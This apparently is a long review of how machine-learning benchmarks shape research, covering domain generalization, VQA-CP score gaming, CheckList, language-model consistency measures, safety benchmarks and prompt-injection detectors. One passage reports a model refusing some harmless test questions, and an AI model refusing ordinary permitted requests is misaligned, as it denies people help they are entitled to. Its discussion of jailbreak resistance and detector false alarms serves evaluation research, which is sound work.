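Later researchers adopted DomainBed's common procedure, which was meant to make comparisons fair. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) compares its method with 18 algorithms, twice the original number. It also reports that the random seeds supplied with DomainBed's code did not reproduce the published results.

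DomainBed scores have since risen much higher, largely because researchers now start from models such as CLIP, which has learned from at least 400 million captioned web images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked whether the specialized methods had improved as well. For each test image, they measured how closely the pretrained model associated it with the correct label before any further training. The finished models were almost always right when this association was strong. On images with a weak association, they sometimes got nearly every one wrong, and a leading recent method did slightly worse than a combination of older ones.

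Some of this is unsurprising, since images that the starting model handles badly are probably difficult. But the lack of progress on them suggests that the rising average came mainly from what the models had already learned, and that the methods under test are still poor at teaching them anything that applies to a new domain.

### Questions with reversed answers: VQA-CP

In visual question answering, a program answers a question about a picture. It can often guess without looking at the picture, because most questions in the standard dataset that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". In 2018 Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues rearranged that dataset to penalize such guessing. They grouped the examples by the question's opening words and its answer, then assigned each group to training or test. In the rearranged dataset, VQA-CP, an answer that is common after certain opening words in training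 tends to be rare after them in the test. According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), the best programs of the time lost more than 20 points on VQA-CP, and the benchmark started a line of research on the problem.

Two years later, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three bad habits in this research. Almost all the published methods relied on knowledge of how the test had been built. Most were also tuned on the test set, since the benchmark had no validation set. To check that a method still worked on familiar data, researchers usually retrained it on the original dataset, in which "yes" and "no" are more evenly balanced, so they were checking a different model from the one they had tested on the benchmark.

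A simplified example shows how much knowing a test's construction can raise a score. Suppose that 90% of the training questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes", and that 90% of those in the test have the answer "no". A program that ignores the picture and the rest of the question can reverse the training frequencies and answer "no" to a random 90% of these test questions. It will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. On data with the same answer frequencies as the training set, it would be right only 18% of the time.

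The researchers built such a program, and it scored 83% on VQA-CP's yes-or-no questions, compared with 73% for the best published method in their comparison. On questions that call for a number, it scored 49%, compared with 31% for the best published method. The program was useless for everything else. On familiar yes-or-no questions it scored 55%, compared with 79% for a standard model, although retraining on the original dataset hid this loss.

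They call the episode an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their evidence is strong for yes-or-no and number questions. On the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work well, the best published method scored 47.2% and a standard model 44.0%. Two years of work had therefore probably produced a modest real improvement, much smaller than the apparent one. The researchers still considered the benchmark useful if people focused on those remaining questions and tested a single model on both familiar and shifted data.

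The underlying weakness persists. *QIRL* (2025) reports that large models also rely on the wording of a question. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tested five models that handle both text and pictures, and concluded that expectations from the text can override what the picture shows. All five have 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the finding may not apply to the strongest current systems.

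### Drawing work without inviting tricks

The four benchmarks give premise 4 some support. VQA-CP is the clearest case, because researchers published a series of methods designed specifically for it within two years. The order of events gives less support for the other three. Researchers had published studies of blurred and noisy images from 2016 onward, before ImageNet-C. The DomainBed articles go back a decade, and specialists in wildlife and medicine had collected much of the data in WILDS because they already had the problem. These three benchmarks may have organized existing interest more than they created new interest. Calling a benchmark the "de facto standard" also describes which test people chose, and would be just as true if the share of papers on corrupted images had stayed the same.

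Without a common test, researchers may ignore a robustness failure or, as in domain generalization, work on it for years without knowing whether they are making progress. But once a benchmark exists, they can raise the score in ways that have nothing to do with the failure. Research on predicting a model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabeled data has the same problem. Yu and colleagues tested ten prediction methods on 1,444 models and found that most did well on artificial corruptions, the type of shift earlier papers had most often tested them on, but poorly on natural shifts.

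The second outcome varies widely in severity. The best methods for ImageNet-C kept more than half of their gains on unfamiliar corruptions, while the upside-down guesser kept none of its gains on familiar data. An augmentation method can only partly match ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, but anyone who reads the description of VQA-CP can exploit its single reversal. A test with many shifts is harder to exploit, so Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks cover several kinds and degrees of shift.

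Mintun and colleagues propose holding out kinds of corruption as well as images. They compare the benchmark's 15 corruptions to a dataset with 15 examples, which nobody would use for both tuning and testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, but these resemble the test corruptions too closely to serve as an independent check. A benchmark's builders could keep some kinds of shift secret or replace them regularly. Either change would make the benchmark less attractive, because secrecy would make it harder to use and replacement would make scores harder to compare from year to year.

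### Testing models as engineers test software

All four benchmarks still report error rates over a dataset, whereas Rostamzadeh and colleagues want developers to test models the way engineers test software. An engineer writes down a condition, states what the program must do under that condition, and records whether it does. According to their 2021 paper, language researchers once tested this way too. A 1986 proposal called for one random sample of sentences and a second set that expressed the same meaning in different words. They think the success of statistical methods in the 1990s pushed this broader testing aside.

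The authors recommend changes to what people test, when they test it and what they publish. Developers should write tests for the corner cases that matter to the task, and rank them by how much harm a failure would do. Some tests should cover the whole system, because errors in one component can compound those in another. Testing should begin when a team sets its objectives, and people with different backgrounds should help decide what the tests cover. The authors offer these as considerations, not a procedure, so each team must work out the hardest step, putting a number on severity, for itself.

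CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies this approach to language programs. The tester picks an ability, such as understanding negation, and writes a sentence with gaps, such as "I didn't [enjoy] the [soup]". Four verbs and 25 nouns turn it into 100 sentences, all of which a sentiment classifier should label negative. If it labels 30 of them positive, its failure rate is 30%. In a held-out set of 10,000 reviews that contained 100 such sentences, the same weakness would lower accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, and nobody reading the score would notice it.

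Other CheckList tests need no correct label. In one type, the tester makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one person's name with another, and checks that the answer stays the same. In another, the tester adds a phrase, such as an insult at the end of a review, that should push the answer in a known direction. Ribeiro and colleagues found that commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed simple tests. In their user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

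These tests detect only failures that somebody thought to test for. A developer could also game them by training on thousands of filled-in templates. The program could then pass the negation test without getting any better at negation in real reviews, much as models trained with Patch Gaussian did well on corruptions that resembled the noise it adds.

Researchers at Facebook launched Dynabench in 2020 as a platform where people look for model failures that nobody has listed. A volunteer writes an example that the current model gets wrong, and other people confirm that the volunteer's answer is right. Developers then train a new model with these examples included, and volunteers try to fool that model in the next round. Developers can't tune a model to examples that don't exist yet. But the examples depend on which model the volunteers were trying to fool, so scores from different rounds aren't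 directly comparable. People also find the failures that are easiest to think of, which may not be the most common or the most harmful.

Some developers publish a "model card", a short description of a model and its performance. According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, most cards report mainly held-out results, sometimes with separate scores for groups of people. The paper's last recommendation is that cards list the tests a model passed and failed and explain how the developers chose those tests. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether a companyuncovered corner cases and kept the results private or never looked for them.

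## How language models and agents are evaluated now

The steering claim dates from a time when most researchers tested models on held-out data. Developers of general-purpose language models usually train on much of the public web instead, then report scores on public collections of exam questions, programming problems and other tasks. The third premise, that held-out error on in-distribution (ID) data dominates published evaluation, isn't literally true of these scores. But the new convention keeps some features of the old one, and the steering claim may depend only on those.

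### What carried over from held-out testing

A language model's training data are so varied that it is hard to say what would count as a different source. Hupkes and colleagues noted that outsiders often can't tell whether a test question is new to the model. Training on test questions, which researchers call contamination, inflates the score. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of a benchmark's questions and can work out 70% of the rest. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, but would get only 70% of new questions of the same kind right. Held-out testing is meant to prevent this inflation, so a score on public questions can be a worse guide to ordinary performance than the error rate on a traditional held-out test set.

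Language model scores are still averages that count every question equally, and developers commonly give the model one attempt at each question. Using a single attempt matters more than it did for image classifiers, which normally give the same answer to the same picture every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. An average over single attempts doesn't show whether a model always fails on 5% of questions or fails 5% of the time on every question.

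### What developers advertise

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined which benchmarks developers choose to publicize. They read the press releases and blog posts for 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned and sorted them into 22 categories based on what each benchmark's creators claimed it measured.

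None of the categories is robustness. The researchers also report that none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, harm or safety, or tests resistance to prompt injection. The claim about safety is slightly overstated, because one small category, health questions, is defined to include the safety of the answers. A larger limitation is that the study left out model cards, where developers usually put their safety results. It therefore shows what developers advertise, and they may test a good deal more. Still, developers compete in public through these announcements, and in 2025 they competed almost entirely on ability.

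Baack and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by multiplying the number of developers that mentioned each one by the number of releases in which it was mentioned, then taking the square root. This keeps a company with many releases from dominating the list. A benchmark mentioned by 9 developers in 16 releases would score 12, the same as one mentioned by 4 developers in 36 releases. The top three were AIME 2025, a mathematics competition; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

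Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. These figures are compatible with the growing concentration on a few datasets that Koch and colleagues found up to 2020, because a field can have a few very popular benchmarks and many rarely used ones. AIME 2025, for example, appeared in almost half of the announcements. If benchmarks steer developers, the few popular ones probably have most of the influence.

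Benchmarks seem to have become popular largely regardless of their quality. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that. Since July is about the middle of the year, this is roughly the share one would expect if developers had ignored the criticism.

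### When scores approach the maximum

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 97%, chance can move a score by up to 1.5 points either way, so a lead of half a point is weak evidence that one model is better. Of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 71.9% were no more than about three years old. Likely reasons for this turnover include saturation and new model abilities, such as using software tools, that older tests did not cover.

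When models saturate a test, developers may replace it with harder questions and never learn why the models still fail on some of the easy ones. But a nearly perfect average may also make the remaining failures more interesting, which is how Goodfellow explained the surge of work on adversarial images after 2013. A recent benchmark from Google fits the second pattern.

### Right once and right every time

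*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The set has 136 original questions, each with three variants that change details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. To be included, an original had to be solved by at least three of four people. The team also kept only questions that at least one of several recent models had gotten wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests.

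Each model answered each question six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, the usual single-try accuracy is *c*/6. The team also computed the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right:

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers, four per question, are right.

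Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. For the fourth question, C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the model's score for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. The table gives the real results for the five best models.

| Model | One try | Four tries at a question, all right | Four tries at each question in a family, all right |
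|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The last column averages 86%. Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 answers counts as failure. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The tested models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions.

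This clustering also means that the measure combines lack of ability with inconsistency. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy barely falls when it has to be right four times instead of once, so it mostly misses the same few questions every time, which suggests that it lacks the ability to answer them. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six attempts and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

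A model's success on one variant was a weak predictor of its success on the others. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of single questions correctly and got all four variants right in 80.5% of families. If its failures within a family were unrelated, the family score would be close to that, at 0.938⁴ = 77.4%. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so switching to another developer's model would often not have helped. Together, the models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed only 11 times on the other three variants combined.

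In this case, the usual average would not lead someone to pick an unreliable model, which matters for the claim that benchmarks steer research attention. Ranking the 18 models by single-try accuracy instead of by the strictest measure swaps only two pairs of neighbors and ties one other pair. The average therefore ranks the models' reliability well, but it is a poor guide to how reliable each one is. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on whole families, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. Fixing those few failures would raise a model's score only a little on an ordinary leaderboard but a lot under the stricter measure.

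Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they didn't try the variants or answer any question more than once, so the results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. If their errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time.

Most of the models' wrong answers (73%) came from misreading a picture. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its family score on mathematical and step-by-step tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its family score on visual tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. On the harder visual test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 did best of six models, solving 10.6% of the puzzles, while three people averaged 96.1%. The newer models in the table have not been tested on these puzzles, so the two results can't be compared directly.

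### Agents that take many steps

Consistency matters more for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will complete the task about 95% of the time. Real agents can often notice and correct errors, so this calculation overstates the problem, but it shows how a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step can produce a much larger gain in task completion.

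Kelly and colleagues took their all-answers-right measure from 2024 work on agents by Yao and others. They also cite a 2026 paper by Rabanser and others, which found that on several agent benchmarks, consistency from run to run and robustness to small changes had improved more slowly than average accuracy. The steering claim predicts this pattern, since developers who compete on average accuracy have less reason to work on consistency. But consistency may also be harder to improve, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. The choice of measure is becoming more important because developers featured agent benchmarks more prominently in their announcements during 2025.

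### Safety benchmarks that follow general ability

Researchers have also built many benchmarks specifically for safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these benchmarks measure anything that would not improve anyway as models became more capable. They use the term "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differed most. This is the first principal component, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used it as each model's ability score and compared the order of the models on ability with their order on each safety benchmark. The comparison used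 Spearman's rank correlation, which for *m* models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the table, a higher score on each benchmark always means safer behavior.

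| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

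In one study, scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general ability, so a developer could raise them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. On others, more capable models scored worse, so progress would require deliberate work.

Some tests of adversarial robustness correlated strongly with models' ability, while others correlated negatively with it. ANLI, a fixed set of language questions that had fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5% with ability. For image models, the measure of ability was ImageNet accuracy, which had a correlation of 97.9% with scores on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of difficult natural photographs. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a language model break its safety rules) had correlations with ability ranging from −28.4% to −42.8%. Among 63 image models that had all gone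 through adversarial training, resistance to small worst-case changes in ImageNet pictures had a correlation of −41.8% with accuracy.

A fixed set of examples that fooled old models apparently becomes an ordinary hard test as models improve, but resistance to deliberate attacks does not come with general ability. This agrees with the experiments on image classifiers, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on many natural shifts but were little better at resisting attacks. The correlations for jailbreaks were negative (−28% and −31%), but with only 26 models they could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that ability did not help. The models also date from 2024 or earlier and range from very small to fairly large, so the pattern may differ among today's best models.

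Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems that larger models will solve and to work on those that will persist. This advice is sensible if the benchmark score captures the whole problem. But a rank correlation describes only the order of the models, so it could be 100% even if every model made unacceptably dangerous mistakes.

### How safety benchmarks count failures

Researchers have produced many papers and benchmarks on safety. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers published more than 250,000 papers about language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 50,000 of them on safety. The second figure is probably too high, since searches of this kind also pick up papers that mention a safety topic only as background. Even so, safety research grew a great deal while developers were advertising other things.

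Rostamzadeh and colleagues' complaint that test error weighs all mistakes equally also applies to most AI safety benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* In 166 (79%), the main or only result was the share of cases that a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

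Coverage was also narrow. The review found that 170 benchmarks (81%) tested only for known risks with prompts written in advance, while 33 searched for new examples of risks that people already understood. Only five dealt with problems that machine learning researchers have documented for years but safety benchmarks rarely include, such as distribution shift. Two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. Sorting the benchmarks into these categories required judgment, but a few disputed cases would not change the overall imbalance.

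A failure rate is also a poor measure of risk without an estimate of how often the dangerous situation arises. Suppose that two systems each fail on 5% of a benchmark's harmful requests. If such requests make up one in 1,000 of the first system's traffic and one in 100,000 of the second's, the first will fail about 50 times per million requests and the second about 0.5 times. The difference in expected harm would be larger still if the first system gave medical advice and the second gave recipes, because each of the first system's failures would probably do more harm.

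### A detector with a nearly perfect score

Developers still use the traditional held-out test for some components around language models, such as prompt-injection detectors, which block incoming text that seems to contain instructions meant to hijack the model. According to *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), developers typically judge these detectors by a single score on held-out in-distribution data.

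That score is F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of attacks caught, *FP* the number of harmless prompts blocked, and *FN* the number of attacks missed. Shire and Kim trained three detectors, two neural networks and one based on word frequencies, and tested them on ordinary held-out data and several kinds of shifted data. One shifted set contained 872 harmless prompts from public collections that mention subjects such as security or system instructions. Another covered medicine, law, finance and computer code.

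| Detector | F1, held-out data | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked | Security-related harmless prompts blocked | F1, new subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31% | 0.960 |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46% | 0.889 |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46% | 0.951 |

The best detector had an almost perfect held-out score but still blocked nearly a third of the harmless security-related prompts, so a request for help writing a security policy might never reach the model. The researchers chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so a typical service would block a much smaller share of its traffic. The detectors also failed in different ways on new subjects. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks in the computer-code set. The word-frequency detector caught 91.6% of them but blocked a quarter of harmless legal texts.

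F1 can hide a detector's tendency to block harmless prompts about security. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, and 20 of the harmless prompts concern security. If a detector catches 990 attacks and blocks 12 harmless prompts, including six of the 20 about security, its F1 is 1,980/2,002, or 0.989. Allowing those six prompts would raise F1 only to 0.992.

Making the detectors less sensitive did not solve the problem. The researchers tried every decision threshold with five random seeds for each type of detector, and no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking at most 10% of the security-related prompts. Adding harmless prompts with suspicious wording to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same style, but most false alarms remained on prompts from public collections. Mintun and colleagues had found the same pattern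 with corrupted images, where training on altered pictures helped most when the alterations resembled those in the test.

### Designing a benchmark to attract researchers

In *Devising ML Metrics*, an undated Center for AI Safety essay, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue that "metrics drive the ML field", so people who want more work on a neglected problem should build a metric for it. They advise making the benchmark easy to run, reporting a single average, starting with problems on which models score low, and updating it rarely so that scores stay comparable. The essay offers no data, but Hendrycks helped create the ImageNet-C benchmark and the widely used MMLU questions.

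Chu and colleagues found some support for the advice about ease of use in a study of 31 safety benchmarks for language models published between November 2022 and November 2024. Benchmarks with code that ran drew significantly more citations per day than those without available code, but the quality of the code made no detectable difference. A benchmark's citation rate also correlated at 0.71 with the h-index, a measure of citations, of its most prominent author. These findings don't establish causes, and famous researchers may build better benchmarks.

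The 31 benchmark papers did not attract significantly more citations than 382 other papers on the same safety topics, though they did collect more stars on GitHub, where researchers share code. This is a weak test of whether metrics attract attention, because a citation doesn't show that anyone changed research topic and the comparison papers came from curated lists of prominent work. The result still doesn't help the essay's case, since it gives no sign that publishing a benchmark is an especially reliable way to attract attention.

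A popular benchmark can also attract the wrong kind of work. GPQA's creators intended it for experiments on supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Developers instead used its hardest version to measure scientific ability, and it became the second most popular benchmark in their 2025 announcements. *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks also co-wrote, found that GPQA scores closely follow general ability. It effectively amends the essay's advice by recommending that benchmark builders report how closely their scores correlate with general ability and look for safety properties that won't improve just because models get larger.

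The advice to report one average is harder to reconcile with the criticism that averages hide rare and severe failures. However, the headline number could instead be the share of families that a model gets entirely right, so that one wrong variant fails the whole family. The drawback is that this score is less precise. The essay recommends a test large enough to detect a 1% improvement, whereas the family scores of the five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* have margins of error between 4.3 and 6.4 points.

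Following the advice against frequent updates also gives models more time to train on the answers. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. They recommend adding new questions regularly, because people will later expect models to be right every time on tasks that are difficult for them now.
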